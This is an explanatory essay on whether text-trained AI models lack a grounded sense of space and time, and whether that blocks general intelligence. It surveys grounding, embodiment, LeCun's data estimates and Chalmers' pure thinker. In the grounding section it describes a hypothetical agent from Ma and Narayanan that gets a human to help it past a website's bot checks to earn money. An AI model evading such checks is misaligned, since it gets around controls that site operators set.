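# Do text-trained AI models lack a grounded sense of space and time, and does that keep them from general intelligence?

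## What does it mean to say that a text-trained model lacks a sense of space and time?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from human writing. That writing is full of space and time: directions to the station, recipes with cooking times, novels in which people cross rooms. Some researchers think that such a model has only the descriptions, because it has never been anywhere or waited for anything, and that this gap limits how intelligent it can become. *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) states that language models "lack embodied temporospatial grounding, the foundation of human reasoning". *The Missing Root* (2026) compares a model trained only on text to a prisoner in the dark who knows the outside world only through telegrams.

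Whether the critics are right depends on what they think is missing, and they agree on that less than their shared vocabulary suggests. An example helps distinguish the possibilities. A person walks from the door of a room to the window, and a friend asks them to describe the walk and say how long it took. The friend then types the same request to a language model. Both the person and the model give fluent, sensible answers.

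### How the models work

A text-trained model gets its knowledge mainly from predicting the next token in human writing. A token is a word or part of a word, such as "-ing". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how this training works. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the text so far to estimate a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this estimate with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside its network, to make that token slightly more probable in that context. After "she crossed the room in a few", for example, training makes "seconds" more probable and "decades" less probable. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

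Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model has no contact with physical space during this time, and its predictions are checked only against the next piece of text.

Developers then train the model further on tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers can have a computer check the answers and reward correct ones. At this stage, many models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

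After training, the weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. The model works from its weights and its context window, the tokens it can take into account at once. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a testing firm's page on Anthropic's leading public model, lists a context window of one million tokens. A model can pick up a new task from examples in its context window, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that this doesn't change the weights and doesn't persist. If a user tells the model at noon that a room's window is opposite its door, a new conversation at one o'clock starts without that fact unless other software has saved it.

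The order of tokens doesn't show how much time passes between them. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2 at 103 tokens a second, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times faster. The same 500-token account of the walk could take about five seconds to write at the measured speed, or as little as about two in fast mode.

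This account is more complicated for multimodal models and agents. A multimodal model takes in images, sound or video as well as text. One common method represents images and words as vectors in the same space. Training on captioned images moves the vector for a photograph of a room closer to the vector for its caption. An agent is a model that acts through tools. Software called a harness gives the model tools, memory and instructions, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results as new input.

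The leading models of 2026 are multimodal and work as agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* describes Fable 5 as able to work for days at a time in a harness and to check its outputs using vision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, released in September, operates websites and desktop software and troubleshoots on-screen problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises further improvement in computer use from its November successor. These systems may therefore succeed where a text-only model failed in 2023, but their success would not show what text alone can do. Their contact with the world is also still narrow. Artificial Analysis lists text and images as the inputs of Fable 5.2, a later version of Fable 5, and a still image can show the layout of a room but not how long someone took to cross it.

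### Four things a sense of space and time can mean

**Factual knowledge** is the least demanding standard. A model can answer that crossing a room takes a few seconds, and it can calculate that walking five metres at an ordinary pace of about 1.4 metres a second takes roughly three and a half seconds. Questions with known answers test this knowledge, and some critics' complaints concern failures at this level. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes systematic errors in even basic physical reasoning to missing physical grounding, though it adds that research on these failures is still sparse. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed reasoning about physical space among the seemingly simple tasks that leading systems struggled with.

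A correct answer could come from having absorbed thousands of similar sentences. A network has an **internal representation** of the room if, while it produces the answer, it contains a state whose structure matches the room's layout, with the window opposite the door and the walker's position moving between them. Behaviour alone is an uncertain guide to this, so researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple linear formula fitted to the network's internal activity to see whether a quantity, such as a position, can be read from it. In early work that Coelho Mollo and Millière review, probes recovered the coordinates of cities from language models at better than chance, and did better on larger models. The objection to text in *The Missing Root* concerns internal representation. Its remedy is to put continuous shapes and poses into the model's input sequence alongside the words, rather than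 to add a camera or a body.

The person at the window also knows where they are now and roughly how long ago they left the door. **Tracking** means keeping track of one's own position and of elapsed time as things happen. The position can be egocentric, described from the viewer's position (the door is behind me), or allocentric, on a map that does not depend on the viewer (the north wall). Elapsed time here means wall-clock time, measured by a clock outside the model. If someone asks a model "How long did it take?", they could mean the walk in the story or the seconds the model spent writing. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, separates the two. A model has human task durations from its training data and can receive the current time in its prompt, but it has no access to its own speed or to how long it has been generating. Garikaparthi writes, "The model observes tokens,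 not elapsed time". A stopwatch tests tracking in time, and a task in which the system's position keeps changing tests tracking in space. That position can be in a web browser, where an agent has a current page and a cursor location. *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration* objects that language models work without temporal continuity or feedback from the world, which is largely an objection about tracking.

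Finally, the claim can mean that the model lacks **felt experience**, or what it is like to cross a room or to wait. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of sitting down after hours of walking. A model can learn from text how people talk about the relief, but it has never felt it. Test scores are almost no evidence on this question, because a model trained on human reports would produce fluent reports of experience whether or not it had any. The relevant evidence has to come from theories of consciousness and the arguments for and against them.

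A person or device can have some of these four without the others. A patient waking from an anaesthetic knows what an hour is and feels the present moment, but may not know whether one hour has passed or five. A kitchen timer tracks seconds without understanding what a second is.

### Grounding and embodiment

Critics who say that a model's sense of space is not *grounded* can mean any of the four. Grounding is a connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for that does not depend only on other symbols. A dictionary defines words only with other words, and the symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols connect to anything else. Embodiment is having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts in a space. People acquire grounding and embodiment together as infants, so the two are easy to confuse, but a system can have either one alone.

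In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) imagine an agent that has grounding but no body. The agent is a language model that browses the internet, keeps files as its memory, writes its own tools, and tries to earn a certain sum in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and data processing, works out which pays best, and asks a cooperative human to transfer money or get it past a website's checks for bots. The agent has no particular location, but its word "sold" is still tied to something other than words, namely whether the money arrives.

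Coelho Mollo and Millière use SayCan, a 2022 project that joined a language model to a robot, as an example of a system that has a body but lacks grounding. The model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and the robot carries them out. But nobody trained the language model on whether those steps succeeded, so the robot's handling of apples does nothing to determine what the model's word "apple" refers to. The same would be true of "window" if the robot crossed the room to reach one.

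They go further and argue that a model trained on text alone can have the grounding that matters. They distinguish five senses of "grounding", two of which matter here. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to sights, sounds and movements stored in the same mind. Referential grounding ties a word to the thing it refers to. On their account, this requires a causal link to the thing and a history of learning that gives the system the function of representing it correctly. Text provides the link indirectly, since people who had been in rooms wrote about rooms. They note that most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are connected to it just as indirectly. Human feedback provides the function, because raters reward true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes clear the position that referential grounding does not need direct causal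 contact with the world, but does need more than relations between words.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, disagrees. In a dialogue with GPT-4 in *Language Writ Large* (2024), he argues that grounding has to start with the senses and build upwards. In his view, a learner can gain grounding from words only if it already has some from the senses, so a model without sensory grounding cannot gain any from words.

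Harnad's objection seems stronger for space than for uranium. Someone who has never encountered uranium has handled stones and metals, and can build the new idea from those. It is less clear what a text-only model would build the idea of "across" from. The internet agent has a similar limit, since its earnings ground "sold" but not "across the room". Ma and Narayanan write that physical intuition may well need a body, but that intelligence does not need physical intuition. Time is easier to ground for a system without a body, because a clock reading depends on the world and not on other words, and two readings give a duration.

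### The argument

Put in numbered form, the case against text-trained models runs as follows.

1. Text-trained models lack a grounded sense of space and time.
2. General intelligence requires a grounded sense of space and time.
3. So text-trained models cannot reach general intelligence.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across the range of tasks people can do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds people across that range, so whatever keeps a model from AGI also keeps it from ASI. Definitions of AGI differ, notably on whether physical tasks count. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), refers to outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to *OpenAI launches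 GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). Even if Brockman is right, that doesn't refute the argument, because premise 1 is about models that have only text, and Astra works from what is on a screen and acts on a computer.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers examines a closely related argument: language models lack senses, genuine thought requires senses, so language models lack genuine thought. The replies he lists also apply here. A defender of the models can deny the first premise by counting text input as a sort of sense, deny the second premise, or accept the conclusion for pure language models but say that it doesn't apply to multimodal ones.

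The best reply depends on what "sense" means, and the argument works only if the word means the same thing in both premises. If it means factual knowledge, premise 2 is hard to deny, since a system that treated rooms as a mile wide would fail at many ordinary jobs. But premise 1 is then false as a general claim, because the model's answer about the walk was correct. A critic can still argue that writing leaves out too much of this knowledge, but the dispute is then about how much is missing, which test scores can help settle.

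If a sense of space and time means an internal representation of them, both premises are open empirical questions. The early probes count against premise 1, though not decisively. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves warn that structural matches between two sets of things are trivially easy to find, so a critic could accept that a model contains something structured like a map but deny that it represents anything. Premise 2 looks plausible for a system that has to plan a route, but much less plausible for one that proves theorems.

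The argument is strongest when the missing sense is tracking, because both premises then have some support. A text-trained model on its own has no clock and no location, so premise 1 is close to true by construction. General intelligence presumably includes work with deadlines, and Garikaparthi argues that an agent that cannot estimate how long its own actions take cannot schedule itself reliably. But a harness can supply the time and the agent's position without changing the model's weights, so the conclusion might hold for the model but not for the system people use.

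If "sense" means felt experience, critics tend to treat premise 1 as obvious, though there is no agreed test for it. Premise 2 is weak in this version of the argument. Ma and Narayanan treat consciousness and emotion as human properties, not requirements of intelligence, and they think an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could still be intelligent. Even *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* concludes only that models without such experience are at a disadvantage with the deeper meanings of words, not that they can never be generally intelligent.

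An argument that uses "sense of space and time" to mean experience in premise 1 and knowledge in premise 2 does not prove its conclusion. A similar mistake is to assume that what is true of human minds is true of all minds. Chalmers distinguishes the thesis that human thought requires senses from the thesis that all possible thought does, and only the broader thesis applies to AI. *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration* describes grounding as the foundation of *human* reasoning, but that would not by itself establish premise 2.

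The conclusion also uses "cannot", which is a much stronger claim than "have not yet". It therefore requires premise 1 to hold for any amount of human writing, however well a model learns from it. Showing that would take an argument about what language can convey, since no list of mistakes by current models could establish it.

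## Why do some researchers think language cannot supply this sense?

Critics have offered several arguments about what language cannot convey. They are largely independent, so one can fail while another survives.

### Words that lead only to other words

The oldest argument uses the example of a dictionary. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains an unknown character with other unknown characters, and looking those up leads only to more. Harnad used this example in 1990 to pose the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them and not only to the people who read its output. He called meaning that only the readers supply "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

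Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment (1980), in which a person who can't read Chinese follows written rules for turning Chinese questions into Chinese answers. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but nobody in the room understands Chinese. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks ChatGPT is a real Chinese Room. He asked it in Chinese who the artist Ai Weiwei is and got a fluent answer, though the program had only ever processed Chinese characters as integers.

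Harnad's proposed solution to the problem, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, starts with iconic representations, which are copies of what reaches the senses. The learner reduces these to categorical representations, which keep only the features that tell one category from another. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and a learner who has enough of them can learn other words from definitions. For example, someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by sight can learn "zebra" by being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

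*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a graph, linking each word to the words that define it, and extracts a "grounding kernel" of words from which all the others can be learned through definitions alone. The meanings of the kernel words have to come from outside the dictionary, which for people means from sensory experience or something innate. On Harnad's view, a text-trained model has no such grounded kernel.

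The most direct reply is that words can get their meaning from one another. According to conceptual-role theories, "across" gets its meaning from its connections with "over", "bridge", "far side" and thousands of other words, and a model can learn those connections from text. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* similarly argues that meanings may well be grounded in other symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad aimed his 1990 argument only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and hoped to solve the problem by adding neural networks. Language models are neural networks, but Harnad wanted those networks to process sensory input, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* treats text as no better grounded than any other symbols. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) survey the arguments on both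 sides in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*.

The conceptual-role reply has a weakness when it comes to space. If someone swapped the words "left" and "right" throughout the world's writing, the pattern of connections between words would keep the same structure. A model can learn that most people write with the right hand and that the heart sits slightly to the left, and still have no way to tell which side is which. Similarly, text gives the ratios between units of time, such as sixty seconds to a minute, but no example of how long a second lasts. These gaps are real but narrow, since one labelled photograph would be enough to tell left from right. Even without the photograph, the model's written directions would be correct because the person following them already knows which side is left, and this dependence on the reader is what Harnad meant by "parasitic."

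### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the marks and sounds of a language, and meaning as the link between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

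The octopus handles small talk well. A then describes a coconut catapult and asks B to build one and report back. The octopus can get by with vague praise because A will interpret it as a meaningful reply, but it could not pick out a coconut if someone put one in front of it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to fight it off. The octopus has nothing useful to offer.

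Today's language models answer the bear question easily. They have been trained on thousands of accounts of bears, whereas the octopus had only overheard two people chatting, so the story was wrong about what text-trained models would be able to say. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about reference, because giving good advice about sticks doesn't show that a model could pick one out. People have often treated the prediction and the claim about reference as one. The analysis *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a Twitter discussion in 2018 and mentions "outright confusion" over it since.

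The octopus is also an odd stand-in for a language model on questions of space and time, because it can sense both. It swims around obstacles, and it can notice how long A takes to reply. A model trained on a transcript of the same messages wouldn't learn how long the pauses were. The octopus doesn't know which English words go with its sense of space, whereas critics say language models have no such sense to connect their words to.

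### What writing leaves out

Even if words can mean something to a model, they may not carry enough information. In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, describe language as one of several ways to compress information, each of which keeps some things and loses others. A musical score, a recording and the skill of playing the piece all hold different information about it. A picture cannot express an either/or, such as "either Picasso or Twombly". Language, they write, works well for describing separate objects, their properties and the relations between them, but poorly for describing irregular shapes, motion or the movements needed to surf a wave.

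They add that a sentence conveys little on its own, because readers supply the rest. In "the box was in the pen", the reader has to work out that the pen is a playpen. Writers can leave this out because their readers all have experience with boxes and pens. This is the most worrying part of the argument for anyone who hopes to learn about space from text, since it suggests that writers say the least about the experiences people share most. Browning and LeCun conclude that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe".

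That conclusion goes further than the argument supports, because many sentences together can carry more than any one of them. No single sentence gives the street plan of a city, but ten thousand sets of directions through it leave few plans possible. Browning and LeCun also accept that a network trained on text stores what it learns as context-sensitive know-how rather than as a list of sentences, so the model's internal format need not have the limits of language. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They wrote that language models had "the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph", but a leading model now takes in a million tokens. Their argument still applies to knowledge that people never write down in any form, because more text wouldn't supply it. Surfing is a plausible example, but the relative sizes of boxes and pens are not, since people write about both.

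Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, argues that language models lack spatial intelligence, the capability that links perception, imagination and action. Li (2025), in *From Words to Worlds*, calls the models "wordsmiths in the dark". People use spatial intelligence to park a car by picturing the shrinking gap to the kerb, or to pour coffee when half asleep. Firefighters in a smoke-filled building depend on a shared instinct that Li thinks language cannot replace. She also argues that language is a one-dimensional sequence, while a world has many more dimensions and has to obey geometry and physics all at once. In a June 2026 essay quoted in Fortune (2026), she writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time".

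Li says that text alone cannot capture the spatial thinking behind several great discoveries, but one of her examples undermines this claim. Eratosthenes knew that the sun cast no shadow in Syene at a certain moment, and he measured a shadow angle of about 7 degrees in Alexandria at the same moment. Seven degrees is about a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about fifty times the distance between the two cities. Somebody had to measure the shadow in Alexandria, but the reasoning fits in a sentence, and a reader who has never seen either city can check it.

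Li's evidence from current systems also isn't really about text, because it comes from leading multimodal models, which had trained on huge numbers of images. She reports that these models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and that they can't navigate mazes. She partly blames the way they process images and video as one- or two-dimensional sequences of tokens, which makes it needlessly hard to count the chairs in a short video. If she is right, training on images doesn't automatically provide what text lacks.

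### Thought that depends on a body

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking uses the body's systems for perceiving and moving. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1999 that concepts are partial re-enactments of perception, so thinking of a chair repeats some of the brain activity involved in seeing one and sitting in it. If he is right, a model that has never perceived anything cannot have concepts of this kind, because it has no perceptions to re-enact.

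George Lakoff and Mark Johnson extended the idea to abstract thought in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). English speakers talk about time as though it were space, so deadlines approach and bad years lie behind us. They talk about quantity as height, so prices rise and fall. Lakoff and Johnson think these expressions reveal how people reason, and that this reasoning depends on having a body that faces forwards and stands upright. Lera Boroditsky and Michael Ramscar found some support for this in 2002. When told that Wednesday's meeting has "moved forward" two days, English speakers disagree about whether it is now on Monday or Friday. People who had just got off a plane were more likely to answer Friday than people waiting to meet them were. Their movement through space seemed to affect how they thought about time.

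However, metaphors are the one part of this theory that a text-trained model gets in full. The links between "ahead" and "later" appear throughout its training data, and it can follow them without having a body that faces forward. The links also depend on language as well as anatomy, since speakers of Aymara, in the Andes, describe the past as in front of them and the future as behind. Barsalou's theory is harder to answer in this way, but it is a theory of human concepts, so Chalmers's distinction between human thought and all possible thought applies to it directly.

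Brooks made an engineering argument in 1990 that intelligence should grow out of systems that sense and act in the real world from the start. He built robots that got around without a detailed internal map because they could keep looking at the world instead. In more recent position papers, Tan and Jaiswal (*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*) argue that AGI requires embodiment, and Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (*Position*) name perception, action, memory and learning as the essential components of an embodied agent. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) draws a more limited conclusion, that language alone is not enough to build a thinking machine, from brain scans indicating that language has its own system in the brain, separate from the systems for other kinds of thinking. This finding only partly supports the embodied view, because thought can be separate from language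 without consisting of perception and movement.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed a related pattern by 1988. Programmers could relatively easily get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could not give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animal sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without effort and don't notice how hard it is. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are bad at it, so it looks harder than it is. LeCun's favourite example is that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while developers with billions of hours of recorded driving still have no car that can drive itself in all conditions.

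Moravec's pattern has held up well, but it describes what engineers find difficult and doesn't show that anything is impossible. Driving is an especially poor argument against learning from text, because self-driving cars learn from cameras and other sensors. If they still learn far more slowly than a teenager, the problem must lie at least partly in how they learn.

### Counting what a child sees

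LeCun has also tried to estimate how little data text contains compared with what a child sees. He multiplies a four-year-old's total waking hours by the data rate of the optic nerves, and compares that with the number of bytes in a training corpus. He has given different versions of this estimate over the years, and the result depends greatly on the assumptions.

*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a data scientist's blog post, records an early version of LeCun's comparison between the data a child takes in through the eyes and the text used to train a model. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each of the two optic nerves has about a million fibres, and at 10 bytes per second per fibre, they carry a total of 20 million bytes per second. Over four years, that is about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A corpus of 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 × 10¹³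 bytes. The child has therefore taken in about 58 times as much data as the model, a ratio LeCun gives as 50.

In September 2026 LeCun repeated the calculation in a keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV, using a tenth of the data rate, 1 byte per second per fibre, and three times as many tokens. A Chinese transcript of the talk, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (幸, 2026), gives the child's waking time as 60,000 hours, which can't be right because four years contain only about 35,000. With the earlier figure of 16,000 hours, the child receives 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The corpus of 30 trillion tokens, at two to three bytes each, contains between 6 × 10¹³ and 9 × 10¹³ bytes. The child's total is now less than twice the corpus, down from fifty times, and LeCun now describes the two amounts as about the same.

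The lower rate is more realistic. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) estimates a human retina's output at roughly 10⁷ bits per second, or 1.25 bytes per second per fibre. It also reports an estimate that people's total behavioural output, everything they do and say, is only about 10 bits per second. Other researchers object that this ignores the unconscious control of movement. The table applies each rate to the same 16,000 hours.

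| Rate | Source of the rate | Bytes in 16,000 hours | Compared with the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes per second per fibre | LeCun, as copied by Le | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times the earlier corpus |
| 1 byte per second per fibre | LeCun's 2026 talk, transcribed by 幸 | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 to 1.9 times the 2026 corpus |
| 10⁷ bits per second per eye | *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* | 1.44 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 to 2.4 times the 2026 corpus |
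| 10 bits per second of behaviour | *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* | 7.2 × 10⁷ | about a millionth of the 2026 corpus |

One small child receives as much raw data as all the public text on the internet, which LeCun says would take a person 400,000 years to read. Since the amounts are equal, the comparison doesn't show that text contains too little data.

The number of bytes in a dataset is a poor measure of how much a learner can use. An uncompressed recording of television static takes up as much space as one of a film, but contains nothing to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure, as distinct from randomness, that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. The paper uses it to help explain why training on text transfers to a wider range of tasks than training on images. On that evidence,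 a model may well learn more from a byte of text than from a byte of visual data. LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text, but he considers this an advantage, because a system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another needs the parts to be related.

Blind children are a bigger problem for the comparison. They get no images through the optic nerve, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also cites an older table that puts touch at 10⁶ bits per second and hearing at 10⁵. At those rates a blind child takes in about 8 × 10¹² bytes in 16,000 waking hours, roughly a tenth of LeCun's 2026 corpus. So a shortage of bytes can't explain a text-trained model's limits. LeCun could answer that touch and movement supply the right kind of information, even in small amounts. That may be true, but he already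 made that argument with Browning, and the optic nerve's data rate doesn't strengthen it.

### Othello and sweeping the floor

Some defenders of language models cite an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model only on sequences of legal moves and found that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The defenders suggest that a model might similarly learn a representation of the world from sentences.

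Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, thinks this doesn't follow. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, Spiegel (2025) notes that a list of Othello moves logically determines where every piece is. We have no reason to believe that a description in words determines the state of the physical world in the same way. Othello is a game of symbols that happens to come with physical pieces, so two people can play it entirely with pen and paper, which is impossible for a physical task like sweeping a floor. Even the Othello model partly relied on shortcuts, such as the rule that if the move B4 has not appeared before A4, then B4 is empty. Rules like that fit the training games but don't hold in every possible game.

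Spiegel suspects that language models consist of vast numbers of such shortcuts. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but people reject it because they know how big fridges are. A model could reject it using only a more detailed grammar that puts "the fridge" and "the apple" in different classes of noun phrase and allows only the apple to be in the fridge. With enough text, he argues, a model could learn a special rule for every sensible combination without ever understanding what the words are about.

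That would take about 100 million rules for a vocabulary of 10,000 objects, one for each ordered pair, and those rules still wouldn't cover an object that was new to the model. Storing one rough size for each object takes 10,000 entries and works for new pairs without further learning. Spiegel himself says that training tends to find whatever is easiest to learn, and here the sizes look easier to learn than the grammar.

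Spiegel's point about Othello is stronger. The experiment shows that a model can reconstruct a hidden state when its data determine that state, but how fully writing determines the physical world varies. A surveyor's description of a plot of land can determine its layout almost as fully as a list of moves determines an Othello board, while a novelist's description of a kitchen leaves nearly everything open. The floor-sweeping example depends partly on how AGI is defined. Spiegel counts car repair and cooking among the things an AGI must be able to do, but someone who leaves physical tasks out of the definition could agree with him about sweeping floors and still expect AGI from text.

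### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has drawn much the same conclusion since 2022, but he now supports it with different evidence. In their essay, he and Browning complained that language models lost track of long conversations and could explain long division but not do it. By 2026 he grants that AI writes code, passes the bar exam and wins mathematical olympiads, and he takes his examples of failure from the physical world. In Paris in July, he argued that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul on 12 October, he predicted that the next breakthrough in AI would not come from them (IT之家, 2026, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, a Chinese news report). He said that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much harder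 to predict.

He thinks there is no such thing as *general* intelligence, so he doesn't claim that text-trained models will fall short of it. In the ECCV talk, he described humans as highly specialised. He judges intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn that way. In his view, a system that succeeds because it trained for the task beforehand has shown only accumulated skill. Even very good exam results are therefore hard to use against his view, but researchers can test it by measuring how many attempts a model needs at a task it has never met.

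LeCun wants to replace next-word prediction with world models, which would learn from video, sensors and interaction to predict the consequences of actions. He and Li have each founded a company to build them, so both have a commercial interest in the claim that language models are not enough. His preferred design, called JEPA, predicts an abstract description of a scene rather than every pixel, and discards the detail it can't predict. If a camera films one corner of a room, for example, nobody can work out the next frame exactly, because it depends on whether someone is about to walk in. This is a sensible idea, but it weakens his data comparison, because if a good learner discards most of the visual signal, most of the child's 10¹⁴ bytes shouldn't count.

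The critics also disagree about what could supply the missing sense. LeCun thinks that infants learn a great deal just by watching, because they can hardly affect anything around them before about three months of age. In his view, a system could get much of what it lacks from video. Spiegel expects that adding images and video to language models will not lead to AGI, because the separately trained parts would not share a single concept of a thing. He wants systems that learn by interacting with an environment from the beginning, with one system for all perception and another for all action, whether that is writing a sentence or picking up a cup.

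## Can a mind without senses have concepts or experience of space and time?

LeCun, Spiegel and Harnad all think a mind needs some contact with the world, but they disagree about what kind. Long before computers existed, philosophers argued about whether the intellect needs the senses. Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, and Aquinas that everything in the intellect was first in the senses. Plato and Descartes thought the intellect could work without them.

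### Thinking without sensing

Chalmers sides with Plato and Descartes, at least about minds in general. He opposes what he calls the sense-thought thesis, the claim that a being can think only if it has, or once had, the capacity to sense. Someone who loses their senses and goes on thinking is therefore not a counterexample. Chalmers defines sensing broadly to include input from outside, sensory experience and picture-like representation (such as a mental image), so a clear counterexample must be a thinker that never had the capacity for any of the three.

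The eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna came close to describing a mind without senses. He imagined a man who comes into existence all at once as an adult, floating in still air with his eyes veiled and his limbs too far apart to touch. Avicenna was sure that this man would know that he existed, but not that he had arms and legs. The floating man still has senses, but nothing to perceive with them. Chalmers instead imagines a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery.

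No human has been a pure thinker, as far as Chalmers knows. Helen Keller, sometimes mentioned in this debate, was deaf and blind but could touch, taste and smell. Chalmers thinks that a baby without any working senses would very probably never learn to think, but that an AI system might be different. He imagines one that has no inputs and thinks only about arithmetic, starting with one plus one and eventually proving that there are infinitely many primes.

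This story contains no obvious contradiction, which Chalmers takes as a good reason to think such a system is possible unless something counts against it. One possibility he considers is that scientists might find that all real thinking involves a process that depends on the senses, just as chemists found that water is H₂O. The arithmetic machine would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that schminking would be on a par with thinking. This reply is especially strong when the question is about general intelligence, because a machine that schminks can still produce proofs.

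The other candidates are theories of the mind. According to concept empiricism, sensory experience is part of our concepts. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory basis. According to externalism, what we think depends on our surroundings. This is plausible for "water" but not for "plus". Chalmers helped develop the extended mind thesis, according to which thinking can include tools such as a notebook. Embodied and enactive theorists think it can include the body and its movements. To rule out a pure thinker, one of these theories would have to be true of all thought, but Chalmers finds good arguments only that they are true of some.

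This case is persuasive but, as Chalmers accepts, not conclusive. Its weak point is that it infers what is possible from what we can imagine. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof can imagine that there is a largest prime, even though there isn't one. Some undiscovered fact about thought could rule out pure thinkers in the same way. But critics who say that all thought requires senses need to say what that fact is, and the usual suggestions don't work.

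### Concepts of space and time

Chalmers expects a pure thinker to have concepts from logic and mathematics, a concept of itself, and general concepts such as object, part, cause and law. It could wonder whether anyone else exists and what causes its thoughts, but it could not fully have concepts such as "red", "painful" or "loud".

Chalmers finds space and time harder to place. He thinks our concept of space has at least two parts. One part comes from perceiving space, and he calls what it describes "Edenic space", meaning space as it appears to us in experience. A pure thinker arguably couldn't fully have this concept. The other part is structural, and mathematics can express it completely. In coordinates, a point is a list of three numbers, and the distance between two points is

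√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²).

A pure thinker could use this formula to work out that a room three units wide and four units long measures five units from corner to corner. It would still lack the concept a person gets from looking across at the far corner.

A structural concept also leaves open what it is a concept *of*. Three numbers can specify a place, but they can also specify a colour on a computer screen, as amounts of red, green and blue light. A thinker that had only the formula couldn't tell whether it was thinking about places or colours. Chalmers's pure thinker also has concepts of cause and law, so it could think of the three quantities that determine how strongly objects affect one another, which fits places much better than colours.

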